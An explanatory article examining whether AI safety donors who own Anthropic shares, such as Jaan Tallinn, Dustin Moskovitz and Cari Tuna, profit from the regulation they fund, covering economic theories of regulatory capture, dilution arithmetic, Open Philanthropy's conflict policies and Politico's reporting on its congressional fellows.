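# AI safety donors who own shares in AI companies, and the charge that they profit from regulation

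## The charge, the donors and the company

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and five colleagues founded it in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. From the start they presented it as a company devoted to AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems reliable and under human control. Some of its first investors are also among the largest donors to nonprofits that ask governments to regulate AI. The best known are Jaan Tallinn and the married couple Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Critics say these donors are paying for rules that would make their shares more valuable. Anthropic has faced a similar complaint since October 2025, when David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused it of using fear to win favourable regulation.

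Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so even a small holding from 2021 may now be worth a fortune. It is harder to establish whether such a holding helps explain a donor's behaviour, partly because the charge combines several claims that need different kinds of evidence.

### The charge as a chain of claims

Written out in full, the accusation that a donor profits from AI regulation runs as follows:

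1. The donor holds a stake in an AI company, meaning a share of its ownership.
2. The donor pays for advocacy.
3. The advocacy helps to produce a rule.
4. The rule raises the company's value.
5. The gain reaches the donor, or the prospect of it sways the donor's choices.

The accusation is true only if all five claims are true. Share registers and grant databases can show whether a donor owns shares and funds advocates. Influence over legislation is much harder to trace, because legislators hear from many groups at once and might have passed a bill without any particular one. The legislation could raise or lower the company's value. A rule that costs Anthropic money or slows its research would leave its shareholders poorer. The last claim has two parts because a donor who has promised to give away all profits might still favour the company, out of loyalty to its founders or because a larger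 fortune would pay for more philanthropy.

A donor who owns shares in an AI company may fund advocates for reasons other than the shares. Someone who feared in 2021 that AI would become dangerous had the same reason to invest in a company that promised to build it carefully as to fund campaigns for regulation. Timing offers a partial test. If the donor's advocacy began before they owned any shares and did not change afterwards, it is difficult to attribute to the shares.

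A conflict of interest requires far less than the whole chain. It exists whenever a private interest could bias a judgment that others rely on, whether or not it does. A judge who owns stock in a company has a conflict when hearing that company's case, even if the judge is honest and rules against the company. Conduct is biased when the interest changes a decision, which can happen without the person noticing. A corrupt motive further requires that the person act in order to profit.

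Ownership records are enough to show that a donor has a conflict of interest. Showing bias requires a comparison, such as between the donor's grants and those of similar donors who own no shares, or between the donor's attitude to rules that would help the company and to rules that would hurt it. Proving motive usually takes private messages or testimony. The two sides can therefore easily end up arguing about different claims. A donor's sincerity is a good reply to an accusation of corruption, but the conflict of interest remains, and proof of share ownership alone does not show that the donor did anything wrong.

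Donors may spend their own money on whatever cause they like, but the term can still apply to them because other people rely on the organisations they fund. A legislator who asks an AI policy group for advice may assume that the group is independent of the AI industry. If the group's main funder owns part of an AI company, the legislator would want to know, however good the advice is.

### Three theories of self-interested regulation

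Economists have long studied why a company, or its owners, might welcome regulation. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which treats regulation as something politicians supply and industries demand. A government can give an industry subsidies, keep out new entrants, hold back substitute products or fix prices. The few firms in an industry each stand to gain a lot from such favours, so they organise and lobby for them, while the cost falls on millions of consumers who each lose too little to organise against them. The result is usually called regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve the firms it governs instead of the public.

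Stigler's theory works best when the firms in an industry want the same thing. If some large AI companies support a rule and others fight it, "capture by the industry" is a poor description, and a critic needs a theory about differences between firms. Steven Salop and David Scheffman supplied one in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). They showed that a firm can profit from a measure that increases its own costs if the measure hurts its competitors more. The competitors then produce less or charge more, which lets the firm raise its price. Roughly, the price the firm can charge at its existing output must rise by more than its average cost. For example, an industry-wide wage agreement can benefit a firm that relies on machines when its rivals rely on labour.

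Compliance with an AI law might work in the same way. Suppose a law requires every developer to spend $10 million a year on audits. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), so the expense would barely affect it. A start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend a fifth of it on audits. But if legislators exempt small companies, only large ones pay for audits, and the start-up gains ground on Anthropic.

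Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked on regulation in the US government, described a third pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). The title refers to American laws that ban Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported them on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day each week. The two groups did not have to meet or conspire. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable public reason to act, and the bootleggers gave them quieter support. Yandle argued that regulation with both kinds of backing is especially likely to pass and to last.

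Critics of the AI safety donors in effect accuse them of being Baptist and bootlegger at once. That would make their motives nearly impossible for outsiders to judge, since a sincere campaigner and a profiteer would make the same donations. Partisans also tend to forget that the bootlegger's support for Sunday closing in Yandle's story does not show that it is a bad law. Sunday closing may still reduce drunkenness, and one would have to examine the law itself to find out.

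### How much a donor could gain

The money that a donor would personally make from a rule is the product of three quantities:

*personal gain = stake × change in company value × retained fraction*

The retained fraction is the part of an investment gain that a donor keeps for personal use instead of giving away. Anthropic's co-founders are not among the donors in question, but they are a useful example because their figures are public. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each holds about 240 million shares. That is about 1.3% of the company at its listing. They have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (ABC News, 2026) values at $112 billion at the listing price. If they keep the promise, their retained fraction is 20%. If a new law raised the value of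 a $1.5 trillion company by 1%, or $15 billion, each co-founder's shares would gain about $200 million, and the co-founder would keep $40 million of that.

The formula yields zero for a donor who gives away the whole gain, whatever the law does to the share price. This is a strong answer to the claim that the donor gets richer, but a weaker one to the claim that the shares influence the donor, because the donor would still decide which causes receive the extra money.

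The middle term is only the change in value that the rule causes, not the whole rise since the donor invested. Anthropic's value has grown enormously since 2021, mostly for reasons unrelated to any law, such as demand for its products. The term can also be negative, and the formula then gives the donor's personal loss.

### The donors

Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook in 2004 and later the software company Asana. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former reporter for *The Wall Street Journal*, give away their wealth through a foundation called Good Ventures. Good Ventures is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving has long been one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and the couple's shares have since gone to a nonprofit.

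Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who was a founding engineer of Skype and of the file-sharing service Kazaa. The World Economic Forum's profile *Jaan Tallinn* says that Tallinn also co-founded two organisations that study or campaign on catastrophic risks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. It also lists Tallinn as an early investor in Anthropic and in DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. Both organisations are older than Anthropic, so Tallinn was concerned about AI before owning Anthropic shares. *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list*, published by Estonian World, called Tallinn's place between AI companies and the groups that want more scrutiny of them an "unusual position". *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reported that Tallinn told the BBC in December 2026, when Anthropic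 was newly listed, that AI training should pause.

### The first round of investment

In early 2021 Dario Amodei approached Tallinn and others about financing the new company, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), a Russian-language article on how the investment made Tallinn a billionaire. On 28 May Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a Series A round, the usual name for a start-up's first large sale of shares to outside investors. Tallinn led the round, joined by Moskovitz, James McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others whom the company did not name.

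Anthropic did not say how much each of them put in, and it gave no valuation. Secondary accounts put the valuation at $550 million, but this is unconfirmed. If that figure is right and includes the $124 million of new money, the Series A investors together bought about 23% of Anthropic. If it excludes the new money, they bought about 18%.

In 2021 these investors were buying into a research group. Amodei said in the announcement that the company expected to focus on research in the immediate term, and it planned to make large AI systems easier to steer and interpret. Buying the shares as a bet on future AI laws would have taken unusual foresight. But this only concerns why the investors bought, and a conflict of interest depends on what they hold at the time of the advocacy.

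The second round, in 2022, raised $580 million, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Anthropic said that Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round. Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Polaris Ventures, invested again. Anthropic did not list Moskovitz among the investors.

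### From $124 million to a listing

Much larger investors followed. *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the venture firm Notable Capital joined the Series E round of March 2025 at by far the highest valuation it had accepted in 25 years. Anthropic was still behind OpenAI at the time, and many thought the price too high. Fourteen months later, the investment firms Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led a Series H round of $65 billion (*AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, *Washington Examiner*). *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (Inquisitr, 2026) puts the company's valuation by then at $965 billion. The Series A round supplied less than a thousandth of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by the time it filed for its listing, a total given in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*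 (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The table lists the amount raised and the valuation for four of Anthropic's share sales, omitting several rounds in between. The last column divides the amount raised by the valuation, assuming that each valuation includes the new money.

| Date | Sale of shares | New money for Anthropic | Valuation | Part of the company sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Series A | $124 million | $550 million (unconfirmed) | 23% |
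| March 2025 | Series E | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 6% |
| May 2026 | Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion | 7% |
| November 2026 | Public listing and private placement | $105 billion | about $1.5 trillion | 7% |

Anthropic priced its initial public offering (IPO) on 18 November 2026 at $83 a share, above its first proposed range of $70 to $78. Oreskovic reported that the company raised $79.4 billion, while Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, put the offering at roughly $81 billion, the largest on record. The difference matches the roughly 24 million shares that existing holders had planned to sell alongside the company, which would have brought them about $2 billion. Seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy a further $26 billion of stock privately.

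Trading began the next day, and the shares closed at $97.17. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, wrote that the company's value briefly passed $2 trillion and ended the day at $1.27 trillion. Those two figures appear to use different share counts. The $1.5 trillion valuation is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. It implies about 18 billion shares, which would put Anthropic's value at the close at around $1.76 trillion. The $1.27 trillion figure implies only 13 billion shares.

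Investors do not seem to have regarded regulation as good news. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), reported that some of them were worried before the sale about a possible crackdown by a Democratic Congress, among other things. This describes a general mood about regulation of the whole industry, so it is little evidence of how investors viewed the particular laws that the donors' grantees support. But it fits poorly with the idea that any AI regulation must push the share price up.

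A share in Anthropic carries little power over the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing US companies make before a listing, a body controlled by the co-founders has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, can elect most of the board. An early investor's conflict of interest is therefore mainly about money. The largest outside shareholders are businesses. EconoTimes reported Amazon's and Google's expected stakes after the listing in *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). If a law raised Anthropic's value, Amazon alone would receive about a seventh of the gain.

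### Why a stake grows less than the company

Multiplying an early investor's original investment by the growth in Anthropic's valuation overstates the investor's fortune, because it ignores dilution, the fall in an owner's percentage when a company issues new shares. Someone who holds 100 of a company's 1,000 shares owns 10%. If the company issues another 250 shares to new investors, the same 100 shares are 8% of the total. The holder has not lost money, provided that the new investors paid a fair price, because the company now has their cash. But that cash accounts for part of the increase in the company's valuation, and it belongs to all the shareholders, including the new ones. The early investor's gain is the rise in the price of each share they hold.

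The co-founders' holdings show the effect over a few months. Lichtenberg valued each holding at $14 billion before the listing, or about $58 a share, and the listing price was 42% higher. The whole company's valuation rose by 55% between the Series H round and the listing. The figures are rounded, but one would expect a gap of about this size after Anthropic had sold 7% of itself to new shareholders.

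Dilution compounds over time, since each share issue shrinks a percentage that earlier issues have already reduced. Employee shares add to it, and Cameron reported that Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options and 1.1 billion other share awards. The company's valuation rose 24-fold from the Series E round to the listing, but Faisal put the gain of early backers such as Notable at roughly 15 times their money. If they bought at the Series E price, dilution cut their percentage stake by more than a third in twenty months.

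Series A investors have also been through every later round. On the unconfirmed valuation of $550 million, Anthropic's value multiplied by about 2,700 between May 2021 and the listing. An investor who sold nothing and kept the same percentage of the company would have turned $1 million into $2.7 billion. If new shares had cut that percentage by three-quarters, a figure assumed only for illustration, the $1 million would have become about $680 million.

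## Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the accusations of 2023

A donor can have close ties to an AI company without owning shares in it. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy granted $30 million, in three yearly instalments, to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory in its second year. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its work on safety and governance.

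### What the OpenAI grant bought

Open Philanthropy (2017) explained the decision at length because the grant was much larger than its others in the field. It expected the main benefit to come from working closely with OpenAI, rather than from the research the grant would fund. It reasoned that if AI that could transform society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the result than organisations that only worked on reducing risk. Karnofsky could use his board seat to argue for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend, and for early analysis of policy problems. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week.

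OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with the larger proposal. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) interpreted the grant as the price of the seat. Hoffman considered a more innocent explanation, that Open Philanthropy had $30 million to spend on AI and nobody else could absorb it, but rejected it because it contradicted the published reasons for the grant. Karnofsky more or less agreed with Hoffman, saying in a later interview that the grant was partly meant to get a board seat for a few years while OpenAI was young.

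The grant page also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The advisory roles may matter more than the living arrangements, which have attracted the most comment. Open Philanthropy had concluded that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two organisations best suited to such a partnership, and it wrote that this judgment rested largely on the views of its technical advisers, without saying which ones. If Amodei and Christiano were among them, OpenAI's own staff helped make the case for funding OpenAI.

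Neither the 2017 grant nor the board seat gave Open Philanthropy a financial stake in OpenAI. OpenAI had no shares at the time, and the grant carried no right to later profits. A shareholder gains when a company's value rises and can usually sell, but Open Philanthropy had given its money away and would gain nothing financially however valuable OpenAI became. The board seat gave Karnofsky a vote on how OpenAI was run, which he had a duty as a director to use for OpenAI's purposes and not Open Philanthropy's. Early Anthropic investors were in roughly the opposite position, since they owned part of the company but had little influence over how it was run.

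Influence can still create a conflict of interest. Someone who has spent $30 million of a foundation's money on a laboratory, and then served on its board for years, has a reputation that depends partly on how the laboratory turns out. Karnofsky left the board in 2021.

Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, worked at OpenAI during part of his term as a director there, before leaving to co-found Anthropic. OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019, and Karnofsky has since disclosed that he has a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through her.

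### Karnofsky between the funder and the company

Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety, when his wife, Daniela Amodei, became president of Anthropic. He had co-founded Open Philanthropy and served as its chief executive, a post he later shared. In April 2024 he left for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. He said one reason was that, given his marriage, Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his part in its funding decisions.

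After the move, Karnofsky no longer made grants, but he still worked on issues that concerned Anthropic. According to *Holden Karnofsky*, a short biography from the Berkman Klein Center, he wrote at Carnegie about how voluntary commitments such as the Responsible Scaling Policy could reduce the risks of AI. This policy is Anthropic's own set of rules for managing the dangers of more powerful models. Karnofsky was therefore using his position at an independent institution to write in support of an approach that his wife's company had adopted.

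In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, which did not announce the appointment but confirmed it the next month when reporters asked. He was a "member of technical staff" who reported to the chief science officer and worked on the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). He later led the development of the version of the policy that Anthropic published in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.

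Others have also moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, described quitting after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Carlsmith had led the team that examined Open Philanthropy's main assumptions about AI. Two organisations with similar worries will naturally hire similar people, but a grantmaker who might one day want a job at Anthropic has a private interest in the company's goodwill, which records of share ownership don't show.

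### The question about a pause

Around the time of the move to Carnegie, a member of the public asked Karnofsky whether he was doing anything about his financial interest in AI, such as selling the shares. The questioner wrote that Karnofsky would now be trying to influence national policy, and that he was perhaps among the ten people who would personally lose the most if governments paused AI development.

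Karnofsky replied that his wife was not planning to sell or give away all of her equity. He said that the decision was hers, and that her shares carried important voting rights, so disposing of all of them could affect how Anthropic was governed. He also doubted that doing so would make much difference to his conflict of interest, since nobody could call him impartial while he was married to the company's president, "equity or no". He did not rule out a full sale or donation later.

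He called the conflict of interest significant, said it was not going away, and left readers to decide how far to discount his arguments. In his defence, he said he had publicly stated that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. He also believed that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares, if it affected them at all.

The questioner was right about the scale. At the November 2026 listing price, each Anthropic co-founder's shares were worth about $20 billion. If a pause halved the company's value, Daniela Amodei would lose about $10 billion. The co-founders had pledged to give away 80%, so only about $2 billion of that loss would be money the couple could have kept. The sums were smaller when Karnofsky answered, but still very large for one household.

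Critics of the AI safety donors usually say that owning Anthropic shares makes people too keen on regulation. The questioner had the opposite worry, that the shares would make Karnofsky too timid about the most drastic regulation. Both could be true of different rules, but someone who makes both complaints has to say which rules help Anthropic and which hurt it.

Karnofsky's voting-rights argument for keeping the shares was reasonable in 2024, but it may have weakened. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 listing documents as giving the founders control of Anthropic through a special Class F share. If that control does not depend on how many ordinary shares a founder keeps, the founders would lose little power by selling them. Karnofsky's argument that a sale would change nothing is only partly right, because selling would not remove a husband's loyalty to his wife's company but would remove a financial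 stake worth billions of dollars.

His claim about the effect of his advocacy is hard to check without a list of everything he has advocated, and the later evidence is mixed. Transformer reported that in 2026, when he worked at Anthropic, he favoured getting AI companies to do more to reduce risk without slowing them down. He presented this as pragmatism, but critics called it motivated reasoning. Safety measures that do not slow a company down are unlikely to cost its shareholders much.

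### What the conflict policy covered

Open Philanthropy had rules for situations like Karnofsky's. The public summary of its policy defined a conflict of interest as an actual or perceived clash between private interests and official duties. Its examples included a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee.

Each grant investigator, the employee who examines a possible grant and recommends for or against it, keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that might matter. The list includes relatives, romantic partners, close friends and former employers, and the investigator updates it at least once a year. The legal team reviews the list with the organisation's leaders and decides how to handle each serious conflict. For a milder one, the investigator may only have to tell the people who approve the grant. For a worse one, an independent reviewer may have to assess it.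 For the most serious, the investigator must withdraw from the decision. Separate rules forbid all staff to trade shares in companies on a restricted list.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* keeps nearly all of this and now generally discourages staff from sitting on grantees' boards. It suggests that they attend board meetings as non-voting observers instead. Staff may still join a board under certain conditions, but the organisation now advises against arrangements like the one with OpenAI in 2017.

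These rules work best when the grant goes to the person or organisation that creates the conflict. If Open Philanthropy had considered a grant to Anthropic, Karnofsky would have been an obvious candidate for recusal. The accusation about regulation concerns a less direct route, in which Open Philanthropy pays a policy group, the group helps to change a law, and the law changes the value of Anthropic. This conflict can exist even if no employee's spouse works for the policy group. The rules would apply to such a case only if the investigator listed the Anthropic shares as a relevant interest and the lawyers agreed that a policy grant could affect them. Even then, recusing an employee would not address the interests of the couple who fund the grant.

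Most of the disclosure is also internal. Open Philanthropy used to publish its staff's relationships with grantees alongside its grants, but in August 2017 it generally stopped and took down most of the earlier disclosures. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that some of them intruded needlessly on the privacy of staff and grantees. Open Philanthropy kept a few that people had already discussed publicly or that were important to the case for a grant, and the OpenAI page still carries its disclosure. Privacy is a fair reason to leave out whom a junior employee is dating, but the change means that a legislator who looks up a policy group's grant will usually not learn whether anyone at the funder had a conflict of interest or stepped aside.

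### What Politico reported

In October 2023 the US political news outlet Politico published an investigation reporting that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find temporary government posts.

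The placements suited anyone who wanted influence over AI law. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in *Fortune*, summarised them. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was directing Congress's inquiry into AI with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and each of those three had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come to Congress straight from OpenAI, while the Senate was discussing a plan to license AI developers. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for committees that help to write AI rules. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay for staff in the federal government.

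Open Philanthropy's own records support the main part of this. The organisation put $2,869,940 into the first class of 15 fellows and lists each fellow's host (Open Philanthropy 2022). Two worked in Congress, one of them for Heinrich, and three in federal agencies. The other ten went to think tanks and similar organisations. The programme covered biosecurity as well as AI, so not all the fellows worked on AI.

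Horizon was advertising its fellows' placements on social media that August, so Lazzaro's description of the operation as covert is too strong. Horizon's website also disclosed that Blumenthal's fellow came from OpenAI, and the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, cited the site when it retold Politico's story. A constituent who called a senator's office would probably not have known who paid the person answering questions about AI, but a reporter could find out from public pages.

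Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 24 times what the first class of fellows cost. But spending is a poor measure of influence here, because fellows already work in the offices where lobbyists have to request meetings. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the page that invited applications for the second class, listed drafting legislation among the duties of fellows in Congress.

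### How the fellows were supposed to help AI companies

The claim that all this benefited OpenAI and Anthropic was an inference, and Politico's critics of the programme reached it by two different routes.

Some argued that the fellows belonged to a network that drew attention to distant catastrophes and so distracted Congress from problems that AI was already causing. AI companies would then escape more immediate restrictions. This argument fits oddly with the charge that donors profit from regulation, because it says that companies gain when Congress regulates them less.

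Others thought that Congress would regulate in a way that suited the leading AI companies, a version of raising rivals' costs. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, argued that only some companies could cope with a licensing system, and that it "concentrates existing monopolies". The New American, a conservative magazine, reprinted Raji's argument. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist, told Politico that any limit on who may work on risky AI would favor today's leading companies.

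Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Politico he expected the opposite. He said rules for the most advanced models would burden companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the start-ups and independent researchers who build less dangerous systems. Smaller developers would therefore become more competitive.

The disagreement is about who would need a licence. If every AI developer needed one, Raji would probably be right, because the largest companies can most easily absorb fixed costs. If only the developers of the largest models needed one, Levine would have the better argument about start-ups in general, though a start-up that wanted to train a model of that size would still face the cost. In October 2023 licensing was only a plan, so neither side could cite a threshold in force.

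Both arguments also treated OpenAI and Anthropic as a pair, though Open Philanthropy's ties to them were different. Its ties to OpenAI were an old grant and a board seat that Karnofsky had given up two years earlier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also led a fundraising round for Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Its ties to Anthropic were Moskovitz's investment and Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei. A rule that helped OpenAI and hurt Anthropic would have hurt both men financially, though Karnofsky's household would have gained on any OpenAI equity Amodei still held.

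### How the funder and the fellowship replied

Moskovitz made a separate statement to Politico about his own investment. Levine replied for Open Philanthropy that Horizon was a separate organisation. Its founders had first run the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows themselves. Levine said Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows".

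Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, gave a fuller defence the next month in an interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Zwetsloot described the relationship with Open Philanthropy as hands-off from the beginning, and said that Horizon took no policy positions and that the fellows and their host offices decided what the fellows worked on. Horizon's fundraising policy, according to Zwetsloot, required it to refuse money from donors who seemed to want particular policy outcomes. Asked about fellows from large AI companies, Zwetsloot said that some former employees were quite critical of the companies because of what they had seen there. Zwetsloot had also worked at OpenAI as a contractor for a few months.

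The early paperwork shows a larger role for Open Philanthropy than these replies suggest. The first call for applications, in 2021, went out in its name, and the selection criteria included "sufficient alignment" with its longtermist priorities, meaning its concern with how present choices affect the distant future. For the second class, Open Philanthropy, the fellow and the host all had to agree before a fellowship could be renewed. Open Philanthropy had therefore set the programme's purpose and helped decide what kind of person to look for, though Levine may well have been right that Horizon's founders did the daily work of choosing and training people.

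Horizon also had limited financial independence at first. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy was meant to be one of several funders, and an editor's note in the interview named two others. Good Ventures donated $11.8 million to Horizon in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That is more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit.

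There is better evidence that the fellows did not all promote the same position. The Washington Examiner, an unfriendly source, counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It also found that some fellows had published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI and against burdensome regulation. Horizon said it did not screen applicants for ideology. A funder who wanted obedient lobbyists would probably have chosen different people, though one who wanted more people in government to take AI seriously might have been content with this group.

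### Which parts of the charge held up

Politico's investigation was strongest on who had invested in AI companies and who was paying for policy staff. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, as the company announced in 2021, and Open Philanthropy was funding people who worked on AI policy inside government. It is less clear whether that counts as paying for advocacy, because fellows answer to the senator or agency that hosts them, and Horizon gave them no positions to promote. It seems fairer to say that Open Philanthropy paid to increase the number of officials who were likely to share its concerns.

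The investigation did not show that the fellows had produced a rule. A fellow in the right office has an opportunity to shape a bill, but someone would still have to find out what the fellow did there. Later reporting had the same difficulty. Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced AI chips. The Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it, and Banks's office did not respond.

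There was even less evidence for the remaining claims. Raji and Levine made opposite predictions about how licensing would affect the leading companies. Nobody had estimated how much Anthropic would gain, or produced evidence that the hope of such a gain had affected a grant.

The timing is mostly evidence against the charge. Open Philanthropy had funded work on AI risk since 2015. It was the main funder of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University that was hiring AI policy researchers in 2019, two years before Moskovitz bought Anthropic shares. The fellowship began recruiting a few months after the purchase, so the dates don't completely rule out the charge, but the fellowship looks like a continuation of Open Philanthropy's earlier work.

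Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has called the fellowships a conflict of interest because, he said, the AI industry was placing its staff in Congress. He was wrong about the fellows, since a nonprofit paid them and, as far as Politico's retellings show, most had not come from AI companies. But the fellowships did create a conflict of interest, because senators relied on people whose salaries came from a couple with an investment in Anthropic and from a grantmaker whose co-founder was married to Anthropic's president. The senators' constituents had good reason to want to know about it.

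## Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna: shares moved to a nonprofit

In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna gave a nonprofit the Anthropic shares that had drawn Politico's attention. Their spokesman has declined to name the nonprofit. The gift answers the simplest version of the charge, that the couple get richer when AI rules help Anthropic. It does less to settle whether the shares could still affect what the couple fund, because they may control the nonprofit.

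### The investment and the promise

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's Series A round in May 2021, and neither he nor the company has published the amount. He also served as a non-voting board observer, according to a New York Times article excerpted on the discussion site LessWrong in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). The article gives no dates for the role.

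An observer cannot approve or block anything, so Moskovitz had less formal power at Anthropic than Karnofsky had as a director of OpenAI. But observers usually hear much of what directors hear, which can include the company's finances and its views on pending laws. A donor who pays for policy work and sits in on these meetings could learn which rules the company would welcome. Nobody has produced evidence that Moskovitz used the role this way. Still, it gave him a closer connection to Anthropic than an ordinary small investor has, and giving away shares does not undo that connection.

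Moskovitz told Politico in October 2023 that the returns on his investment would go to philanthropy. His statement was credible. In 2010 he and Tuna had signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by wealthy people to give away at least half their fortunes. The tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* show that their foundation had received about $6.1 billion in contributions by June 2024.

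But the promise was a weak remedy for a conflict of interest, because it had no deadline and nobody could have made him keep it. He still owned the shares, and he could have changed his mind if they became worth far more than he expected, as they soon did.

### When the couple gave the shares away

Published accounts disagree about the gift's date and size. Mike Levine, who had answered Politico for Open Philanthropy in 2023, said on the couple's behalf in the New York Times article that they transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling the stock on the public market.

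The usual figure for the gift, $500 million, appears to come from a *Fortune* profile of the couple published on 10 November 2025. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) lists among their donations a $500 million stake in Anthropic that they had moved into a "nonprofit vehicle". It gives no date for the move and no source for the number. The online reference page *Dustin Moskovitz*, on Longterm Wiki, later dated the transfer to November 2025 and described it as a portion of the couple's stake.

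Levine's date deserves more weight, since he speaks for the people who made the gift. The November date is probably a misreading. Someone who found no date in the *Fortune* profile could easily have mistaken the month of publication for the month of the transfer. Longterm Wiki's own summary of the gift gives only the year, 2025.

The couple probably gave away all their Anthropic shares. Levine's explanation makes little sense otherwise, because they would still have profited from selling any they had kept. But the newspaper paraphrased him, and he did not explicitly say that they had kept none.

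The $500 million could plausibly have been Moskovitz's whole stake in Anthropic. It was 0.8% of the company at the March 2025 valuation of $61.5 billion. If dilution had halved his percentage since 2021, he would have started with 1.6%, which would have cost about $9 million at the unconfirmed Series A valuation of $550 million. That is 7% of the $124 million round, a reasonable share for one of several investors. Longterm Wiki estimates that he invested $20 million to $50 million, but gives no record of what he paid. On the same assumptions, that investment would have grown to between $1.1 billion and $2.8 billion by March 2025, and $500 million would have been only part of it.

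### What the shares are worth

Kevin Bass, a critic of Anthropic who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), wrote in September 2026 that the shares had grown in value from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion. Multiplying $500 million by the growth in Anthropic's valuation between its March 2025 and May 2026 funding rounds gives $7.8 billion, so Bass may have used a similar method. That method ignores dilution, so it overstates the shares' value.

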